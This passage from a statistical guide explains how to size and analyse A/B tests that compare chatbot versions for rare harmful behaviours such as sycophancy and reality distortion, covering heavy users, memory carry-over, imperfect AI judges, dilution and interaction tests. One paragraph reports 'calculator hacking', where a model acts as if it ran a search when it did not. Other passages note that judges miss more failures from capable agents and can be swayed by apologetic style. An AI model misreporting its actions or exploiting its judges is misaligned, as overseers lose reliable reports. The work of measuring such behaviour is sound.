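The delta method treats the rate as a ratio of two totals, events and conversations, both of which would change if chance had put different users in the arm. Let R be the rate in an arm. For each user, the analyst calculates d, the number of events minus R times the number of conversations. This is the user's surplus or shortfall of events for someone who chats that much. With K users and m̄ conversations per user:

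standard error of R ≈ (standard deviation of d) / (m̄ × √K)

Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, tested the delta method on simulated data from 1,000 light, medium and heavy users. The true standard error was 0.00895. Treating all observations as independent gave 0.00522, and the delta method gave 0.00908. A mixed effects model, a common way to analyze grouped data, estimated the rate as 0.547 when the true rate was 0.667, because it in effect averaged over users rather than observations and the light users had lower rates.

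Clustered standard errors are another way to get nearly the same result. This method adds a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of conversations by the same user. The term is positive if both outcomes are on the same side of the average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the method to benchmarks with related questions, such as several about the same passage of text. The clustered standard errors were 1.1 to 3.05 times the ordinary ones. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 1.2 to 9.

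A bootstrap over users estimates the standard error without a variance formula. The analyst recalculates the difference between the arms hundreds of times, each time giving every user a random weight that applies to all of that user's conversations. The standard deviation of those differences is the estimate.

Bakshy and Eckles checked such methods with A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version, so every significant difference is a false positive. With two weeks of search data, an analysis that treated records as independent gave false positives nearly 50% of the time. The bootstrap over users kept the rate close to the intended 5%. For comparison, ignoring a design effect of 1.95 would raise the false positive rate to about 16%.

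All of these methods work best when many users have events. When only a few do, the analyst can still use the coin comparison by tossing one coin per affected user instead of one per event. Suppose a test records 16 events in the treatment arm and 5 in the control arm, a difference that looks significant (p = 0.027). If one user accounts for 10 of the 16 and nobody else has more than one, the comparison is 7 affected users against 5, and the p-value is 0.77.

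### More days or more users

Running a test for longer adds conversations, but many come from users already in the test. Li and Yu examined 500 YouTube experiments in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024). If each day had brought a new set of users, confidence intervals would have been 73% narrower after 14 days than after one. With the same users, they were 58% narrower for crashes and only 24% narrower for the number of daily active users.

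Their formula for this is the design effect with days in place of conversations. These averages imply a correlation between days of about 0.11 for crashes and 0.55 for daily activity. Crashes are probably the better guide to harmful replies, since both are failures that don't occur in most sessions. At a correlation of 0.11, the interval could never shrink below about a third of its one-day width, however long the test ran. A company that can do either should therefore add users before extending the test.

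### When one user gets both versions

Some tests assign a version to each conversation instead of each user. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) did this with software agents, so the same person could work with several variants. Because each user appears in both arms, stable differences between users largely cancel out, and most of the design effect disappears. But the design only works if a conversation with one version doesn't influence the next conversation with the other.

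Chatbots with memory break this condition because they save details from past conversations and add them to later prompts. If the new version encourages a user's false belief and saves it as a fact about that user, the old version may read that saved fact the next day and go along with the belief. The resulting event counts against the old version.

Several experiments have found that memory changes behavior in this way. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chats from 38 people, then asked models for personal advice with and without that context. Adding a memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

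*PersistBench* (2026) found that switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models it tested. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), memory systems increased sycophancy more than giving the model the full chat history did, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories. None of these experiments passed memories from one model version to another in a live test, so the size of the carry-over in such tests is unknown.

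Carry-over makes the arms look more alike. Suppose the new version doubles a rate of 1 in 10,000, but carry-over raises the old version's rate to 1.25 per 10,000 and lowers the new version's to 1.75. This halves the difference, so detecting it takes four times as many conversations, about 940,000 per arm. Even then, the estimated rate ratio would be 1.4 instead of the true 2.

*How do you A/B test an LLM when results aren't deterministic?*, from the software company GrowthBook, recommends assigning versions to users, which prevents this within a test but not between tests. Kohavi (2012) and other Microsoft researchers described a Bing experiment whose effect on users lasted about three weeks after it ended. In another case, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and their behavior had not fully recovered three months later. Bing had been reusing the same groups of users across experiments.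 The remedy was to randomize again for each test, which spreads previously affected users evenly across the new arms. Companies testing chatbots have even more reason to do this, because a chatbot's memories can last until someone deletes them.

### Does a chatbot's randomness require a larger sample?

A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt, and some guides conclude that its tests need more data than tests of ordinary software. *The A/B Testing Trap* (tianpan.co, 2026) puts the required sample at "typically 3–5x larger". GrowthBook advises a "conservative multiplier" when a company can't plan separately for tasks of different difficulty. An earlier tianpan.co article (2026) argues that a chatbot adds variance beyond the differences between users, while a button's color does not.

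For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual sample size formula already accounts for both the variance between questions and the variance between answers to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance into these two parts. If an outcome occurs with overall probability p, they always add up to p(1 − p), the variance in the formula. Multiplying the sample size again to account for randomness in the answers would count that randomness twice.

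Consistent behavior toward each user increases the sample a test needs, as two hypothetical chatbots show. The first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a harmful reply in every conversation. The second always harms one user in 1,000 and never harms anyone else. With one conversation per user, both require the same sample size. With 20 conversations per user, the design effect is 1 for the first chatbot and 20 for the second, so at the same base rate, the second needs 20 times as many conversations.

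The guides' argument is stronger for quality scores, whose variance can't be calculated from their average. A company that plans with the variance of an older, more predictable feature will underestimate the sample size it needs, and tianpan.co sensibly advises measuring the variance for the specific task. A variance measured on real chatbot replies already includes their randomness, so it needs no further multiplier.

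A threefold or fivefold increase may still be right for a particular chatbot, because heavy users alone can produce a design effect that large. The company can estimate its own factor from past logs by dividing the delta-method variance of an event rate by the ordinary variance. For very rare behavior, the estimate will be rough because it depends mostly on the few users who had more than one event.

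## How errors in automatic labeling hide a rare change

The sample sizes so far hold only if the judge labels every conversation correctly, but real judges miss some events and flag some conversations that contain none. Sensitivity is the share of true events that the judge flags, so a judge with 90% sensitivity misses one event in ten. Specificity is the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged, so a judge with 99.9% specificity wrongly flags one in a thousand of them. Even at that specificity, most flags will be false if only one conversation in 10,000 contains an event.

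### More false flags than events

Suppose, as an illustration, that a new version doubles a rate of 1 in 10,000 and the company uses a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. With a perfect judge, 235,000 conversations per arm would give 80% power. With this judge, the expected counts are:

| | Control arm | Treatment arm |
|---|---|---|
| True events | 23.5 | 47 |
| Events the judge flags | 21 | 42 |
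| Non-events the judge flags | 235 | 235 |
| Total flags | 256 | 277 |

The flagged rate rises from 0.109% to 0.118%, so a doubling of the behavior looks like an 8% increase. Only about 8% of the old version's flags are correct. The false flags add the same number to both arms on average, but they also add chance variation, so the expected gap of 21 flags between the arms is smaller than its standard error of 23. The test's power falls to about 15%, and restoring it to 80% takes 2.2 million conversations per arm.

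OpenAI describes this as a trade-off between precision (the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe) and recall (sensitivity) in a footnote to its 2025 figures on sensitive conversations. To get useful recall, the company has to tolerate some false positives. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It estimates that the same share of messages contains possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI did not give the precision or recall of its detection system.

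A low flagged rate limits how many flags can be false. The rate of 35.2 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues reported was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Even if all those flags were false, the judge's specificity would be about 99.96%. A simulation based on recorded conversations with an earlier model predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for the same behavior, which implies a specificity of at least 99.998% on the simulated replies, apart from sampling error. Some judges therefore have far higher specificity than the one in the example. However, a low flagged rate doesn't limit how many events the judge misses. Comparing the predicted rate with the rate after release doesn't reveal missed events either, because both rates come from the same judge.

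### Why specificity matters more than sensitivity

These are the conversations needed in each arm to detect the same doubling with different judges:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that are true, old version | Conversations per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 235,000 |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 262,000 |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 471,000 |
| 90% | 99.99% | 47% | 456,000 |
| 100% | 99.9% | 9% | 1.8 million |
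| 90% | 99.9% | 8% | 2.2 million |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5% | 6.8 million |
| 90% | 99% | 0.9% | 20 million |

A judge that misses half the events but never flags a harmless conversation doubles the required sample. If the judge catches 90% of events but wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, the required sample is multiplied by more than 80. Catching every event would reduce the main example's 2.2 million conversations by less than a fifth, while lowering the false-flag rate to one in 10,000 would reduce them by almost four-fifths.

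A company can usually make a judge stricter by raising the score at which it flags a conversation. Suppose this lowers sensitivity to 50% but raises specificity to 99.99%. The test would then need 1.1 million conversations per arm, half as many as before. The stricter setting is better for comparing two versions, though it would be a bad choice for finding users who need help. However, the test would mostly count blatant cases, and subtle ones may not change in the same way.

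### Correcting the flagged rate

If the company knows the judge's error rates, it can work backward from the flagged rate to the true one. The flagged rate is the sum of the true events that the judge catches and the non-events that it wrongly flags. Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

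For the old version in the example, the corrected rate is (0.00109 − 0.001) / 0.899, or 1 in 10,000. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for language-model judges. They show that raw judge rates overstate low true rates and understate high ones. With the judge in the example, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below about 1%. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the raw rate is about 11 times the true rate.

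The correction removes this bias but not the noise. It subtracts the same constant from both arms' rates and divides by 0.899, so the difference between the arms and its standard error grow by the same factor. The test still needs 2.2 million conversations per arm. With 235,000 per arm and a true increase of 1 per 10,000, the 95% interval for the increase would typically run from about −1.1 to +3.1 per 10,000. The corrected rate for the old version would be negative about 9% of the time.

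All of this assumes that the company knows the specificity exactly. In practice, it has to estimate specificity by comparing the judge's labels with human labels on a calibration set. Suppose people label 10,000 conversations as harmless and the judge wrongly flags 10 of them. The best estimate of the false flag rate is 10 per 10,000 (a specificity of 99.9%), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.8 to 18.4 per 10,000. The corrected base rate could then be anything from zero to about 7 per 10,000.

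Uncertainty about sensitivity adds much less to the variance here than uncertainty about specificity. Lee and colleagues' variance formula multiplies the uncertainty about specificity by the squared share of non-events, which is almost 1, and the uncertainty about sensitivity by the squared share of events, which is 1 in 100 million. Their rule for dividing the labeling effort would give about 92 labeled non-events for every labeled event in this example.

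Even a well-divided calibration set would need about 1.9 million hand-labeled non-events to estimate the base rate to within 50% in either direction. It would need that many even if the judge had labeled unlimited conversations and the company knew the judge's sensitivity. People could get the same precision by labeling 154,000 random conversations and ignoring the judge.

An A/B test avoids part of this problem if the judge's specificity is the same in both arms, because the unknown false flag rate cancels when the rates are subtracted. The company can then learn that the new version adds about one event per 10,000 conversations, but not how large that increase is relative to the old rate. The same flagged rates mean a 15% increase if the false flag rate is 4.8 per 10,000, and more than a tripling if it is 10.5.

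### When experts disagree about the right label

The hand labels also contain errors. For OpenAI, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model replies in serious mental health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If every reply had a correct label and the clinicians made independent errors, equally often on good and bad replies, this agreement rate would mean each clinician was right about 82% to 87% of the time.

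OpenAI chose these conversations because they were difficult. Reviewers would almost always agree that help with a spreadsheet formula doesn't validate a delusion, so overall specificity can be very high even when agreement on hard cases is low. But true events and false flags are both likely to be hard cases. A majority vote of three reviewers would raise an accuracy of 85% to about 94%, again assuming independent errors. Voting helps less when reviewers disagree about what a good reply is, because the majority's answer is then only a convention. In that case, the company needs a more detailed written definition before the test starts.

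### Adding human labels from a random sample

Prediction-powered inference combines human and automatic labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The judge labels every conversation in an arm, and people label a random sample of them. The average difference between the human and automatic labels in that sample is used to correct the judge's overall rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for large samples this estimate varies less than the Rogan-Gladen estimate. A tuned version gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative.

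*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) found that the fraction of human labels this saves is roughly R², the squared correlation between the human labels and the judge's. For rare events, R² is close to sensitivity times precision. In the example, R² is about 7% under the old version and 14% under the new one, so people would still need to label about 208,000 conversations per arm, compared with 235,000 without a judge. At a base rate of 10%, the same judge would save 88% of the labels.

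The method is unbiased, but it wastes human effort when the behavior is very rare, because almost all conversations in a random sample are harmless and everyone agrees on them. People can contribute more by checking the conversations that the automatic labeler flags.

### Two-stage labeling

In two-stage labeling, a cheap judge screens every conversation. People or a stronger judge then check all the flagged conversations and a random sample of the unflagged ones. If the second check is accurate, it removes the false flags, and the company compares confirmed events between the arms.

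If no one reviewed the screener's flags, the company would need 2.2 million conversations per arm to detect the doubling. With accurate reviewers and a screener that has 90% sensitivity, it would need 262,000 per arm, close to the 235,000 needed with a perfect judge. The reviewers would have to check about 600 flags across both arms.

Reviewers check a sample of unflagged conversations to find events the screener missed, but this sample can only reveal a problem if the screener misses many events. If reviewers check 10,000 unflagged conversations in each arm, they should expect to find 0.1 missed events in the control arm and 0.2 in the treatment arm. Even if they find none, the true rate of missed events could be as high as about 3 per 10,000, three times the base rate. Each missed event they do find would also have to be scaled up to about 26 to represent the whole arm. Adding these scaled-up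 counts to the comparison would lower its power from 80% to roughly 35%, so it is better to test the confirmed flags and use the unflagged sample as a separate check. Drawing more of that sample from conversations that the screener scored just below its threshold would make the check more sensitive.

In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, screened the conversations and Claude Opus 4.5 graded those that passed. To validate the screener, they ran both models on 5,000 conversations with user feedback. The screener removed 78.4% of all conversations, but also about 12% of those that Opus graded as having moderate or severe potential for distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. A sample of that size provides little information about how often the screener misses the rarest grades. They found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076%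 of conversations, a rate at which 5,000 ordinary conversations would contain about four cases.

A stronger model is cheaper than people for the second stage, but it only works if the two judges make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models at scoring text against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. In the example above, if the second judge confirmed half of the first judge's false flags, the test would need about 1.2 million conversations per arm.

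Model prices are also a weak reason to leave out human review. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) reports a cost per call of $0.000195 for a cheap judge and $0.00156 for a strong one, for items of about 600 tokens. At those prices, screening all 524,000 conversations in the test would cost about $100 with the cheap judge and $820 with the strong one. Long conversations would cost many times more, but reviewing 600 flags by hand is a modest task for a company deciding whether to release a model to millions of users.

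### When the judge makes different errors in each arm

So far we have assumed that the judge has the same error rates in both arms. That may not hold, because the new version writes differently. Its replies may be warmer, longer or more likely to include warnings, and any of these can affect how the judge labels them.

When a behavior is rare, a tiny difference in how often the judge wrongly flags each version can create a false increase or hide a real one. Suppose the true rate stays at 1 in 10,000, but the judge wrongly flags 10.9 per 10,000 harmless conversations with the new version and 10 with the old one. The flagged rates are then the same as if the behavior had doubled. With 2.2 million conversations per arm, the test would report an increase 80% of the time, although the behavior had not changed. If the judge instead wrongly flags 9.1 per 10,000 with the new version, a real doubling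 would leave the flagged rate unchanged. In both cases, collecting more conversations would make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

A style change can sway a judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 models which of two replies was safer, then added an apology to the start of one chatbot's replies and changed nothing else. That chatbot's win rate rose by 10 to 15 percentage points with five of the judges and fell by 8 with another. The effect may well differ in size in a current A/B test, because these judges are now old and compared pairs of replies, whereas a judge in an A/B test usually labels one conversation at a time. But a new version that apologizes more before giving the same harmful advice could still look safer than it is.

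More recent evidence comes from software agents, where running a program's tests shows whether a judge was right. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three current models judge code changes from 35 agents on 250 programming problems. On comparable problems, the judges wrongly accepted failed changes from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than from the less capable half. If the same pattern holds for chatbots, then when a company upgrades to a more capable version, the judge would miss a larger share of its bad advice, hiding some or all of an increase in harm.

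These errors also affected comparisons between successive versions. When one agent moved to a new configuration, its success rate on the tests changed by −0.4 points (interval −5.2 to +4.4), but labels from two of the judges showed significant improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points. Across 60 comparisons, the main problem was that the judges' labels indicated an improvement when the test results were inconclusive, which happened eight times. The labels never turned a significant improvement into a significant decline or the reverse.

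Measuring the judge's errors on the old version and using them to correct both arms can make a comparison less accurate. In Li's data, this increased the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an even worse case, with two small models answering biology questions. One was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but after a correction with shared error rates it appeared 33 points less accurate, and the interval excluded zero by a wide margin. Prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model got the direction right but overestimated the gap at about 15 points.

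Poor judges caused part of this damage. When a judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 100%, the correction divides by a number close to zero and magnifies any mismatch between the models. In the chatbot example, the correction divides by 0.899, so it magnifies very little. But a mismatch of 0.9 per 10,000 between the two arms' false flag rates is already as large as the effect the company wants to detect. Confirming that the rates are this similar would take about 2 million hand-labeled harmless conversations per arm.

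Monitoring the judge over time doesn't solve this either. *Who Drifted* describes a method in which the current judge regularly rescores a fixed set of human-labeled examples. This detected a silent change of judge model in all 60 trial runs. But the set contains no replies from the new chatbot version, so it cannot reveal errors that those replies cause, as *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* points out. It can still show that a provider has updated the judge halfway through a test. Labeling both arms' conversations together, in random order, keeps such an update from affecting one arm more than the other.

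The best protection is to have people check the flags from both arms without knowing which version wrote the replies. Accurate reviewers remove false flags from both arms, so a small difference in specificity between the arms no longer matters. But a reply's style can sway reviewers too. Li cites earlier work in which training a model on human feedback made people more likely to accept its wrong answers, which is a particular concern for chatbots trained on thumbs-up clicks.

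Differences in sensitivity remain, because reviewers never see most of the conversations that the judge leaves unflagged. But sensitivity would have to fall by half, from 90% to 45%, to hide a doubling completely, and reviewers might detect a drop that large in the unflagged sample. After such a drop, they should expect 1.1 missed events among 10,000 unflagged conversations from the treatment arm, compared with 0.2 at 90% sensitivity, and would find at least one about two times in three. A single missed event wouldn't prove that the judge had become less sensitive, but it would justify labeling a larger sample before release.

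## Why averages stay flat when a minority of sessions changes

A chatbot can get much worse for a few people while its overall scores barely move, even if the judge scores every session (one conversation) correctly. The change may affect such a small share of sessions that the rest dilute it, or an improvement elsewhere may cancel it out. The company may also be tracking a metric that doesn't change with the behavior, or even rises with it. More data can overcome dilution, but it can't fix cancellation or a badly chosen metric.

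### How unaffected sessions dilute a change

Suppose that in 1% of sessions the user believes someone is persecuting them. The new version raises the share of these sessions with a bad reply from 2% to 10%, while the share in all other sessions stays at 0.1%. Sessions with a bad reply are now five times as common in the affected group, but the overall rate rises only from 0.119% to 0.199%, a rate ratio of about 1.7.

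Suppose also that the company tracks a satisfaction score with a standard deviation of 1, and that a bad reply lowers a session's score by one point. The new version adds 8 bad sessions per 100 in the affected group, so that group's average falls by 0.08 points. The average over all sessions falls by 0.0008. For a score, the sample size formula uses the variance of the score instead of p(1 − p):

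n ≈ 7.85 × 2 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

This gives 24.5 million sessions per arm. The company can manage with far fewer if it counts bad replies, looks only at the affected group, or does both:

| What the company measures | Affected sessions per arm | All sessions per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction in all sessions | 245,000 | 24.5 million |
| Satisfaction in the affected group | 2,450 | 245,000 |
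| Bad replies in all sessions | 390 | 39,000 |
| Bad replies in the affected group | 134 | 13,400 |

Restricting the satisfaction score to the affected group cuts the total number of sessions needed a hundredfold, because the other 99% of sessions add a lot of random variation and no effect. Restricting the count of bad replies only cuts the total to about a third, because unaffected sessions add variation to the count mainly through their few bad replies. With 39,000 sessions per arm, the company should expect about 46 bad replies in the control arm and 78 in the treatment arm, including about 39 in each arm from unaffected sessions. If unaffected sessions never produced bad replies, a count across all sessions would need about 14,700 sessions per arm.

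The restriction also means the judge has to read only 268 sessions across both arms instead of 78,000. But with only about 3 events in one arm and 13 in the other, an exact test is safer, and it would need roughly 160 affected sessions per arm.

The company doesn't have to identify the affected group perfectly, but defining it too broadly is better than defining it too narrowly. A topic filter that catches every affected session but is five times too broad, covering 5% of traffic, would raise the total from 13,400 to about 15,400 sessions per arm. A filter that catches only half of the affected sessions and nothing else would double the total to about 27,000.

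### Faults in part of the traffic at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic lowered the quality of Claude's replies. They show how a fault in part of the traffic can be hard to recognize, although they did not come from a new model version in an A/B test.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes Anthropic's postmortem. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. Misconfigured servers corrupted replies from Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days and from Sonnet 4 for just over a week. A compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, for almost two weeks. Anthropic said the bugs had different symptoms on different hardware platforms and occurred at different rates, so user reports did not point to any single cause.

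The averaging period also affects how serious the routing error looks. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), describes the error as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, with more impact from August 29. An average over the whole month would have hidden much of that increase.

The share of requests affected doesn't determine the share of users affected. If a fault hits 16% of requests at random, a user who sends ten requests has a better than 80% chance of getting at least one degraded reply. If the system instead keeps sending each user to the same server, 16% of users get only degraded replies and everyone else gets none.

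According to InfoQ, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and quality checks in more places. Both measures suit faults that affect only a small share of requests or tasks. An evaluation can't detect a routing error if its own requests always reach the right servers, and an average score over many tasks may barely change when a fault affects only a few of them.

The company had similar trouble in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, each of which affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. One change was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning only once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning on every later turn too, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive.

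At first, Anthropic found it hard to tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments also made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. Comparing only sessions resumed after an hour's break would have avoided most of the dilution, but someone would first have had to suspect that the break mattered.

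### Opposite effects that cancel

Suppose half of all sessions have the chatbot's memory on, and bad replies occur in 1 in 1,000 sessions whether memory is on or off. The new version raises the rate to 1.5 per 1,000 with memory on and lowers it to 0.5 per 1,000 with memory off. The overall rate stays at 1 per 1,000, so no sample size can reveal a change in it.

Testing each half separately reveals both changes, but the deterioration is harder to detect because a higher rate varies more by chance. Detecting it takes 78,500 memory-on sessions per arm, compared with about 47,000 memory-off sessions per arm for the improvement. With 47,000 sessions of each kind per arm, the company has 80% power to detect the improvement but less than 60% to detect the deterioration, so it could easily announce that the new version is safer without memory and unchanged with it.

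### Ratings that rise with the behavior

Flattery seems to make people more satisfied, whereas the satisfaction example assumed that bad replies make them less satisfied. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half, chosen at random, got a version that endorsed their actions, and the others got one that did not.

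People who talked to the flattering version rated its replies about 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. They were also about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. If the bad replies in the earlier example raised satisfaction by one point, a test with 24.5 million sessions per arm would have an 80% chance of showing an improvement.

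Ratings seem to capture some harm. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations in which users showed signs of having been harmed. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above the baseline when users had taken on a false belief, but well below it when they had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, probably because many users in the second group said they regretted it. Satisfaction may therefore be a reasonable metric for harm that people recognize, but it is a poor one for delusions, because they feel true to the person who has them.

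### Choosing groups before the reply

To detect a change in a minority of sessions, the company has to decide which groups to examine, and grouping by topic is an obvious choice. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health or society. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of traffic. The rate also rose with signs of distress, and about one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

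Product settings can matter just as much. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. Its models had begun mentioning goblins in metaphors, and the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so a Nerdy reply was almost 80 times as likely as any other to mention goblins. Memory may matter too. In its post-mortem on GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general increase.

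The company must assign sessions to groups using only information from before the new version could influence them. Otherwise the two arms' groups may contain different kinds of people, and the comparison is no longer randomized:

| Group | Safe to use | Unsafe to use |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The user's opening message | The topic of the whole conversation |
| Session length | The user's typical length before the test | The length of the session itself |
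| Memory | The setting when the test began | Whether the user changed it during the test |
| Age | The age on the account | An age guessed from the whole conversation |
| Distress | Messages from before the test, or the opening message | Signs of distress anywhere in the conversation |

Suppose that in each arm, 1,000 users open with clear signs of distress, and 100 of them get a bad reply. Another 1,000 have milder troubles that they don't mention at first, and 10 of them get a bad reply. The new version asks a warm follow-up question, so the second group mentions their troubles and the judge labels them as distressed too. The rate of bad replies among distressed users appears to fall from 10% (100 of 1,000) to 5.5% (110 of 2,000), although nobody got a better reply.

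With real users, grouping sessions by their opening message is only completely safe for each user's first session of the test, because by the second, the new version may have influenced what the person wants to talk about. In most of the patterns of reality distortion that Sharma and colleagues examined, the distortion grew during the conversation, often because users built on what the chatbot had confirmed. If it also grows across sessions, the new version increases the number of sessions that begin with a delusion. Grouping users by their history before the test avoids this problem.

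The company can check whether the new version changes who belongs to each group by comparing the group's share of users in the two arms. If 1.0% of users count as distressed in one arm and 1.4% in the other, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the new version has probably changed the group's membership. The list of groups should also be short, because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm.

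### Heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT study

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of ChatGPT, shows that average effects can differ from those for heavy users, and that the difference is hard to interpret. The study randomly assigned people to nine conditions for 28 days. Each condition combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with instructions to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked for at least five minutes a day. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, reports that 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, or about 109 per condition.

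With daily use held constant, people in both voice conditions were on average a little less lonely at the end of the study than those who used text, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. On the 1-to-5 dependence scale, the estimated effects were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one.

These advantages faded with longer daily use. As use increased, people with the neutral voice socialized less and showed more problematic use than people who used text. A company that looked only at the average might choose the neutral voice over text and overlook possible harm to its heaviest users.

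The researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot beyond the daily minimum, and the version people used may have affected how long they talked. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Some heavy users of a voice version might have been moderate users of text, so heavy users of different versions may not be comparable. If a voice harms people by keeping them talking longer, holding use constant removes part of that harm from the estimate.

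Some of the starting measures have a milder version of this problem. The researchers measured loneliness and socializing before the study, but first measured emotional dependence and problematic use after participants had spent a week with their assigned version. This weakens the evidence that the engaging voice reduced dependence among people who started with a lot of it.

The study also had too few heavy users to compare them reliably across conditions. The top tenth by usage contains about 98 people, or 11 per condition if they were spread evenly. A comparison of two groups of 11 has 80% power only for differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, which is very large for a change in how a chatbot talks.

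*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* says that any impact on a small population "may not be noticeable when averaging" across the platform. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, only a few triggered the study's classifiers for emotional cues in more than half of their conversations.

A company with millions of users could do better by grouping people by how much they used the chatbot before the test. That would show whether a new version is worse for people who were already heavy users. The company can compare usage between the arms to find out whether the new version turns others into heavy users.

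### Testing whether two groups differ

To show that one group fared worse than others, the company needs an interaction test, which compares the effects in different groups. Finding an increase in one group is not enough. Interaction tests usually need far more data.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) starts from a study with 80% power to detect an average effect, which means the effect is 2.8 standard errors. If the study has equal numbers of men and women, the interaction, which is the difference between the two sexes' effects, has a standard error twice that of the average effect. Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half as large as the average effect, so it is only 0.7 of its own standard errors. To detect it with 80% power, the study would need a standard error four times smaller and therefore 16 times as many people.

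Without them, the study has only 10% power to detect the interaction. Estimates that reach significance will be, on average, more than three times the true size.

The factor of 16 depends on how much the effect varies between the groups, as Gelman's follow-up (2023) explains. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 in two equally large groups. In each row below, the new version doubles the overall rate, which takes 23,500 conversations per arm to detect:

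| New rate per 1,000, group A | New rate per 1,000, group B | Conversations per arm to show that the effects differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 2.25 | 377,000 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 94,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 23,500 |

If a change has opposite effects in two groups, the difference between those effects (the interaction) can be easier to detect than either effect alone. In the memory example, showing that the effect differs between the two halves would take about 63,000 sessions per arm, compared with 94,000 to detect the improvement and 157,000 to detect the deterioration. An interaction test is a good way to catch effects that cancel out in the average when the company has a specific split in mind.

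Researchers often take the shortcut of testing each group separately and concluding that the effect differs between groups if only one result is significant. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this among the reasons so many underpowered interaction studies appear to work. Suppose the control and treatment arms have 12 and 28 events in conversations about relationships, and 14 and 24 in conversations about health. The p-values are about 0.02 and 0.14, so only the first increase is significant. But a direct comparison of the two rate ratios, 2.3 and 1.7, gives a p-value of about 0.5, so there is almost no evidence that the effect differs between topics.

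The company also has to decide whether to compare differences or ratios. When OpenAI tracked the word "goblin" during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy personality, so the ratios showed almost no interaction. But the word was far more common with the Nerdy personality, so the same proportional increase added many more mentions there. For harmful replies, the difference in rates is usually the better measure because it shows how many more people are affected.

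Many release decisions don't require an interaction test. If bad replies to distressed users have risen fivefold, the company should hold back the release whether or not bad replies have risen elsewhere. The interaction matters more when the company wants to release the new version to only some users or find out what caused the increase.

### Searching for an affected group

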